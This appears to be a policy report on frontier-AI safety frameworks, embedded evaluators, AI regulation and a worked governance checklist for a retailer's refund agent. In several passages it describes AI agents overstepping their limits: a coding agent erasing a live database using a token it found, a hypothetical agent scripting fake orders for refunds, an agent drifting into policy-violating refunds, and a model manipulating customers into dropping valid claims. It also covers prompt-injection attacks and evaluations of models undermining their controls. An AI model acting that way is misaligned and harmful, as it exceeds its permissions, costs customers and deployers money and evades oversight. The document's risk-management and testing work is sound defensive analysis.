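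A model reaches one of its thresholds, for automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic's own plan at that point includes logging all critical development work and publishing reports that outsiders review. Its more demanding recommendation for the industry is that developers make a strong argument that even an attacker backed by a leading state could not use the model, or a stolen copy, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

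Anthropic argues in its defence that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

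The argument is partly persuasive, since Anthropic cannot control what others release. But a threshold is useful mainly because the company decides how to respond before it faces commercial pressure. If the response depends on what competitors do, much of that pressure returns. Anthropic partly agrees, and suggests that the best solution is for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

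Outside reviewers already have some influence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and expected Anthropic to change the public version as METR's updated review described. By August, Anthropic had published another report, of 186 pages. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that no pause on its most capable models was necessary if the company followed the safeguards in that report.

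### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees (Apollo Research, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

Anthropic gave such access to six METR staff in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there by agreement. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

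OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the terms of one agreement. Six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research also has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, a reader cannot tell whether a report is short because there was little to find or because the evaluators' view was limited.

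Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. Apollo Research warns that such schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give the evaluators' findings little weight. The companies still decide when to release a model.

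### The European code and California's SB 53

According to GovAI, company frameworks became a basis for law in several places, including the EU, California and New York. The laws mostly require developers to have thresholds but let them choose the levels.

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties, and developers that don't sign it have to show compliance in some other way. Developers that sign its safety chapter define levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and decide in advance which levels they will accept. They must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They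 also report on each model to the Commission's AI Office.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Fines can reach a million dollars per violation.

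A watchdog group soon alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without following its own framework, which OpenAI denies (Nolan, 2026). Under the law, a developer can now be fined for breaking its own commitments. The weakness is that a developer can avoid a violation by promising less, although it has to publish and justify important changes. OpenAI (2026) says its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements.

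*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends setting thresholds in advance for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse. It assesses 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker on evaluation, verification and accountability, and fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

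### US government access before release

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not impose a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing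 Framework* (2026).

Developers and their customers can anticipate a restriction only when the government publishes the threshold for it. If the retailer's refund agent had run on one of the withdrawn models, the retailer would have needed another model or staff to handle about 38,000 requests over 19 days.

### Bills before Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) covers a fourth proposal, which would go much further.

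| Proposal | What sets it apart | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposal, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
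| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar) | A ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with listed "precursor" traits | Introduced in September, not law |

Government approval would take the final decision away from the developer, but a regulator would still have to choose which abilities to list and rely on tests that can miss them. An approval system would also take time to introduce. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would start 18 months after the bill became law.

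### What a deployer learns

These thresholds all concern disasters far larger than anything the refund agent is likely to cause. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The agent would have to wrongly pay out its maximum of 400,000 euros every day for about 685 years to lose 100 billion euros. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar and that its other safety work also covers smaller harms. Anthropic also describes its policy as only one part of its approach. This division of labour is reasonable because no developer can know every customer's refund policy, but a model below every threshold can still be unfit for the retailer's purpose.

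The retailer can still get useful information from the documents that developers publish. OpenAI tested how well Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, which resembles the problem of customers writing that a manager has already approved their refund. The defence's average success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so attacks that used to work about once in 27 attempts now work about once in 476. Someone making 500 independent attempts would still have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, so the retailer would also need to limit repeated claims.

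OpenAI warns that its safeguards may sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running agent tasks and tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or the company's coding tool, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a business connects its own software to the model, as the retailer would, the task stops. The agent might therefore pay a customer and stop before it records the refund. The retailer would have to test for such cases, which are one reason the payment system should block a second payment on the same request.

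A deployer should also check these documents again after release. Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI added a clearer warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Later that month it corrected some of the model's health scores because it had set up the test wrongly. The retailer would find nothing in the card about how often Astra misreads a policy on discounted goods.

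## What a framework for deployers would need to contain

A retailer that wants to know how often its agent misreads the refund policy has to measure this itself and decide in advance how it will respond to the result. Four public frameworks can help. None contains everything a deployer needs, but together they cover most of it.

### Four existing frameworks

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The agency is revising it because a White House plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those references have little to do with how a company tests or stops an agent.

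ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and reviews it uses to run its AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers the management system and does not give an error rate for any particular agent.

Singapore's framework is also voluntary and is the most specific about agents. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies.

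The EU AI Act is binding, but most of its duties for deployers do not apply yet. The delayed duties concern "high-risk" systems. Lawmakers postponed them in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. The table shows the position as of early December 2026. The dates for marking text come from Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

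| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Let people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way (a duty on providers) | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Deployers' duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
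| Deployers' duties for AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the postponed duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk, as the Act defines one, they must suspend its use.

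The refund agent is probably not high-risk. In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) list credit assessment, recruitment and some biometric systems among the uses that may be high-risk, and note that a system outside the category can still do serious harm. They give August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, but the amendment has replaced that date.

High-risk systems in use before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a supplier keeps replacing the model, the exemption may not last long, depending on which updates count as significant.

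### An inventory that lists permissions

For each AI system, a deployer's inventory has to record the supplier and model version, the tools, what each tool can read or change, every credential the system can reach, and the largest loss it could cause in a day. The coding agent that erased PocketOS's live database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Listing the company's AI systems by name would not have revealed that danger.

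IMDA recommends most of this. It says each agent should have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and one central system should issue and track identities and permissions. Otherwise a company can end up with "agent sprawl", in which nobody knows which agents are running. NIST also asks for an inventory of AI systems.

If the retailer wrote down its largest possible daily loss, it would see that its maximum of 400,000 euros assumes no more than 2,000 requests a day. Suppose the agent normally pays 1,200 refunds a day, averaging 75 euros each, or 90,000 euros in total. A daily refund cap of 150,000 euros, enforced by the payment system, would leave room for busy days and apply however many requests arrived.

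### Tiers set by consequence

If every AI system has to pass the same checks, the checks will be too heavy for a tool that drafts emails or too light for one that makes payments. Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's case study, avoided this by scoring each type of IT ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

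The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of the case studies, sets the weight of its review mainly by how much agency a system has. That works less well for the retailer, because an agent that follows a strict procedure can still pay the wrong person. The US banking regulator OCC also puts consequences ahead of technical sophistication. The retailer could use three tiers:

| Tier | Worst day | What approval requires |
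|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 5,000 euros, and the retailer can undo it | 300 test cases, a named owner and an off switch |
| Middle | Up to 200,000 euros | The whole list |
| High | Over 200,000 euros, or harm to someone's health or livelihood | The whole list, and a person approves every action |

The daily cap moves the refund agent from the high tier to the middle one. Teams can choose their own tier this way, but only by accepting a real limit on what their agents can do.

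### Acceptance criteria stated as failure rates

New York City kept its chatbot online after reporters found that it was giving illegal advice. If the city had published a maximum failure rate before launch, it could have tested the chatbot and switched it off if it exceeded that rate.

None of the four frameworks sets such a rate. IMDA recommends repeated tests on varied data without giving a pass mark, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. Safety engineers are used to stating a rate. An architect of driver-assistance systems told Bosch and colleagues that the target for those systems was one failure in 100 million hours. No single number would suit both cars and refunds, but a general framework could require every deployer to write one down before testing, and to treat a missing number as a refusal.

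The retailer might decide to accept a failure rate of at most 2%. To show with 95% confidence that a new version is below that, it can allow at most 47 failures in 3,000 requests. A version that fails 1% of the time would average 30 failures and almost always pass, while one that fails 2% of the time would pass about once in 20 attempts.

An average can hide a serious problem with a rare kind of request, so the retailer needs separate criteria for such requests. For recalled products, it might require no wrong refusals in 300 past cases.

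Employees already check 100 random decisions a day, so the retailer accumulates 5,600 checked requests between releases and can run the latest 3,000 through the new version. But reviewers will have recorded any of the old version's mistakes they missed as correct answers. To estimate how often this happened, a second employee should decide 300 of the requests without seeing the agent's answer.

### Probing for abilities outside the task

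Tests on refund requests would not reveal that the agent can also write scripts. Testers cannot list every ability an agent might gain, but they can list the outcomes the retailer wants to prevent, which are far fewer. For example, the agent should not create an order, send money to a stranger's card, read another customer's file, change its own instructions or split a large refund into several small ones. Testers can then try to bring about each outcome by any means in a sealed copy of the retailer's systems. If they test whether the agent can create an order, they do not need to foresee that it might use a script to do so.

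IMDA comes closest to requiring this. It advises testers to attempt forbidden actions, and describes how the consultancy Knovel tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments. Knovel logged in through seven accounts with limited access and asked indirect questions about four subject areas. It also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether the agent would fill in the rest. These tests check whether known restrictions work. Developers search models for unexpected abilities, but they do so to find much larger dangers, and none of the four frameworks clearly asks deployers to conduct such a search.

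### Triggers, notice and expiry

An approval describes the system that someone tested. The retailer therefore needs a fresh assessment whenever any of these happens:

- The supplier releases a new model version.
- Someone adds a tool or widens a permission.
- The retailer gives the agent a new use, such as handling exchanges.
- The agent does something, or attempts something, that it has never done before.

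IMDA recommends that model updates, changed tools, new business conditions and unusual behaviour trigger a review. It suggests a light review for small changes, such as a reworded prompt, and a full one for a new model. ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. AI Forum New Zealand's *Anticipate and Govern Emerging AI Use Cases* advises organisations to decide in advance when they will pause or reassess an experimental system, because a single review before launch may miss risks that appear later.

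A trigger for new model versions works only if the retailer is told about them. The retailer therefore needs a contract that promises 14 days' notice, access to the new version for testing during that time, and 12 more weeks of access to the old one. IMDA suggests contract terms on security, performance and data protection, and tells companies to narrow an agent's use if the supplier won't provide enough control. The retailer would have to add the notice period itself.

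Triggers also fail when nobody notices the change, so approvals need an end date. IMDA recommends time limits on an agent's access rights. In one of its case studies, the data privacy company Terminal 3 gives its payroll agent a new authorisation each month, with a limit on the total it can transfer. But a company could renew such access every month without reassessing the agent. None of the four frameworks makes approval of a whole system expire by default.

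The retailer could set its approvals to expire after 120 days, which is long enough to skip one release and adopt the next. The agent's payment credential should expire on the same day, so that the agent can no longer pay if nobody renews the approval.

### Monitoring and the power to stop

Amla (2026), in *Preventing agentic AI drift*, describes a customer service agent that granted a refund against company policy, received a glowing review, and then began to grant refunds more freely. Amla works for Kyndryl, which sells AI consulting, and does not name the company in the story, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

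The retailer could detect this kind of drift by counting payments, without reading any cases. If the agent normally pays 60% of requests, chance alone would almost never push the figure above 61.5% over a week of 14,000 requests. An extra 40 wrong payments a day would raise it to 62%, and an alert set at 61.5% would go off in about nine weeks out of ten. Seasonal sales would cause some false alarms. The retailer should always compare the weekly figure with the share paid when the agent was approved, because an agent that becomes slightly more generous each week may never differ much from the week before.

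The retailer also has to define an incident. The definition could include any day with five errors in the sample, any payment outside the policy that the agent makes more than once, and any attempt at a forbidden action. The owner should hear of an incident the same day, and the supplier within two days if the model may be the cause. Keeping logs for six months would meet the legal minimum for high-risk systems, but the retailer may need them for longer to support a claim against its supplier.

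Someone must be able to act on an alert. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* says that proof of oversight is a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It warns that companies often point to an organisational chart instead. IMDA's case study of PwC Singapore describes a role similar to the reviewer's, a "use case owner" who remains accountable for responsible use of the application.

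For the refund agent, this could be the refund manager, with a deputy on each shift. Either should be able to cut the agent off from payments within five minutes, without asking anyone. The agent handles about seven requests in that time, so it could wrongly pay out at most 1,400 euros.

### Rollback and a manual fallback

Stopping the agent leaves 2,000 customers a day waiting. The retailer can return to the old model version if the supplier still offers it. If the new version didn't cause the fault, or if the government withdraws the model, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026, people have to do the agent's work.

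Handling 2,000 requests a day by hand, at three minutes each, takes 100 hours, or 13 employees. Those employees also need to remember how to do the work. IMDA warns that staff may lose this skill when agents take over routine tasks, and recommends enough training and practice to keep it. NIST asks organisations to have ways to switch off a system that does not perform as intended.

The retailer could test all of this together by switching the agent off for one day every three months and moving 13 employees from other customer service work to clear the queue. This could reveal problems that a written continuity plan would not, such as an off switch that needs a password nobody has.

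### The completed list for the refund agent

| Requirement | Entry for the refund agent | Closest existing source |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory with permissions | Reads orders and policy; marks orders as refunded; pays up to 200 euros a request and 150,000 a day | IMDA, NIST |
| Tier | Middle | Dayos's scoring, the OCC |
| Failure rate | Below 2%: at most 47 errors in 3,000; no wrong refusals in 300 recall cases | None sets a rate |
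| Probing | 10 forbidden outcomes, 20 attempts at each, for every new version | IMDA, in part |
| Triggers | New version, tool, permission or use; any new kind of action | IMDA, ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Monitoring and incidents | 100 random cases a day; alert at 5 errors or at 61.5% of requests paid; owner told the same day | EU AI Act (high-risk only), IMDA |
| Rollback and fallback | Old version ready; 13 trained employees; one full day without the agent each quarter | IMDA, NIST |
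| Owner | Refund manager and shift deputies, able to stop payments in 5 minutes | EU AI Act (high-risk only), IMDA |
| Supplier notice | 14 days, with test access; old version available for 12 more weeks | EU AI Act, in part (high-risk only) |
| Expiry | 120 days, after which the payment credential stops working | None for whole systems |

The retailer would have to adjust these numbers as it learned more. If the agent's true failure rate turned out to be 0.3%, for example, a new version could fail several times as often and still pass a limit of 2%.

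### Testing the list against the update

Suppose the supplier announces a new model version with a tool that runs scripts on the order database. The agent could use this tool to create fake orders and refund them, each for less than 200 euros. Without a daily cap, refunding 5,000 fake orders would cost up to a million euros.

Both the new version and the new tool trigger a reassessment. The agent passes with 28 errors on the 3,000 requests, but these tests provide no information about scripts. The inventory is more useful because adding the tool requires an engineer to look up which parts of the database the agent's account can change. The agent needs to mark orders as refunded, but whoever set up the account had allowed it to change everything. The engineer restricts the account to the refund field, so a script can no longer create an order.

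Probing might also have found the problem, depending on how often the agent writes a working script when a tester pushes it towards creating an order.

| Attempts in which the agent succeeds | Chance that 20 attempts reveal it |
|---|---|
| 30% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 1% | 18% |

Testers would therefore probably miss an ability that appears in one attempt in a hundred, but it might still appear when the system handles 2,000 real requests a day.

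If the supplier makes the same change without notice, nobody runs these tests. If an engineer had already restricted the agent's account when drawing up the inventory, the database would still reject the agent's first attempt to create an order, and the attempt would count as an incident. If the account still had full access, the agent could create orders. The daily cap would limit the extra loss to about 60,000 euros on an ordinary day, but customers with valid claims later that day would have to wait.

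The list would miss an ability that the agent uses entirely through permitted actions. Suppose the new version is more persuasive and talks 20 customers a day into withdrawing valid claims, without using a new tool or making a payment. About one of these cases would appear in each day's sample, and a reviewer who saw that the customer had withdrawn the claim might mark the case as correct. Over eight weeks, 1,120 customers would lose about 84,000 euros. Counting withdrawn claims each week would reveal the change quickly, but someone has to think of doing it.

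### What it costs

| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Inventory, tiers and records | 20 |
| Daily check of 100 cases | 1,825 |
| Replaying requests on 6.5 new versions, at 25 hours each | 163 |
| Probing 6.5 new versions, at 48 hours each | 312 |
| Four days without the agent | 416 |
| Owner's time, at two hours a week | 104 |
| Total | 2,840 |

The agent saves staff about 36,500 hours a year, and following the list would take about 8% of those hours. At 30 euros an hour, that would cost roughly 85,000 euros. The estimates for testing are guesses, but doubling both would raise the share only to about 9%. The daily check accounts for most of the cost, and the retailer needs it anyway if it wants to know its error rate.

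The restricted account and the daily cap did the most to stop the scripts, and they took a few hours of an engineer's time. A company that can't do everything on the list should start with these two.

### Would it be more than paperwork?

Organisations can satisfy a framework on paper without changing anything in practice. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* says they often treat NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU rules as documentation exercises, separate from any test of the agent. Nearly all of the large companies in EY's September survey had a formal AI policy, yet a quarter could not detect unauthorised agents.

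This is a good reason to prefer requirements that someone can see working. The retailer cannot fake a day without the agent, and an expired payment credential stops the agent whether or not anyone has read the policy. The inventory is easier to neglect, but an auditor could check it by comparing one agent's actual permissions with those listed.

There is still little evidence that such lists prevent harm. The index in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* separated riskier from safer set-ups in healthcare and finance, but only in its developer's simulated tests. The case for most of the requirements rests on reasoning from past failures. Comparing incidents at similar companies that do and don't meet the requirements would provide better evidence.

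### The burden on small organisations

A shop with 40 refund requests a day would save only about 730 staff hours a year by using an agent. The tests for new versions alone would take 475 hours, because they take the same time however few requests the shop gets. The shop would also need 75 days to collect 3,000 requests.

The European Union accepted a similar argument when it weakened the duty to train staff, citing the burden on smaller companies. Deployers now have to support the development of staff knowledge, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

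Small organisations do have some advantages. The shop can list its AI systems on one page, and one employee can clear the whole queue by hand in two hours. If the shop lowers the payment limit to 50 euros, its agent can wrongly pay out at most 2,000 euros a day, which puts the agent in the low tier if the shop can recover the money. The shop then needs 300 test cases, an owner and an off switch for the agent. If it cannot recover the money, it can have an employee approve each decision the agent proposes, though that would use up much of the saving.

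Businesses could also share the cost through trade associations. Okoro and Radeljić recommend that business associations develop shared resources. A hundred shops using the same agent could pay one tester to probe each new version, although each shop would still have to check its own permissions.

### Are existing risk categories enough?

Some would say that none of this requires a new framework, because the harms are old. IMDA itself writes that the risks "are familiar", and groups them into erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. A script that creates false orders is plainly an unauthorised action, and a company with an ordinary fraud policy already has a category for it.

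The objection is right that a separate category for "emergent capability risk" would add little, since the retailer would still have to say what harm it feared. But the retailer also needs to know when to reassess. It could list unauthorised actions in its risk register, assess them carefully at launch and still miss the scripts a year later. The difference with these systems is that assessments go out of date sooner, and the triggers, probing and expiry dates address this. A company could add all three to its existing risk management without creating a new category.

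### What a deployer cannot do alone

The retailer can draw up the inventory, set the tiers and limits, name an owner, check decisions and train a fallback team without anyone's permission. But it depends on the model's provider for notice of updates and continued access to old versions. Without those, it cannot test a new version before customers use it or roll back to the old one.

Large customers may be able to negotiate such terms, but a supplier may still withhold some information. Okoro and Radeljić note that a customer outside the EU may be unable to get complete information because of intellectual property restrictions, security concerns or limited contractual rights.

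EU law will help only some deployers. Under the July amendment, a supplier whose system another company turns into a high-risk one must generally share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Suppliers of models and tools for high-risk systems must agree in writing what information and assistance they will provide. Suppliers that breach these duties can be fined. But the rules mainly benefit companies that provide high-risk systems, and they start to apply only in December 2027. They give a retailer with a refund agent no right to notice. Lawmakers could extend a simple duty of notice to any supplier whose model other companies use to move money.

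Only a public body is likely to collect incident reports from competing companies. If a new version of a model misreads discount rules at 50 retailers, each may see a small rise in errors and blame chance, while a regulator with all 50 reports would see the pattern. Deployers also depend on governments to say in advance when they might withdraw a model. They depend on developers to test for dangers that no retailer has the expertise to assess, such as cyberattacks.

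A retailer whose supplier refuses to give notice of model changes can partly make up for this by running the same 200 borderline requests every night and comparing the decisions with those made at approval. If about ten decisions normally differ because of non-determinism and 40 differ one night, the model has probably changed, and the owner can suspend payments until someone has tested it.
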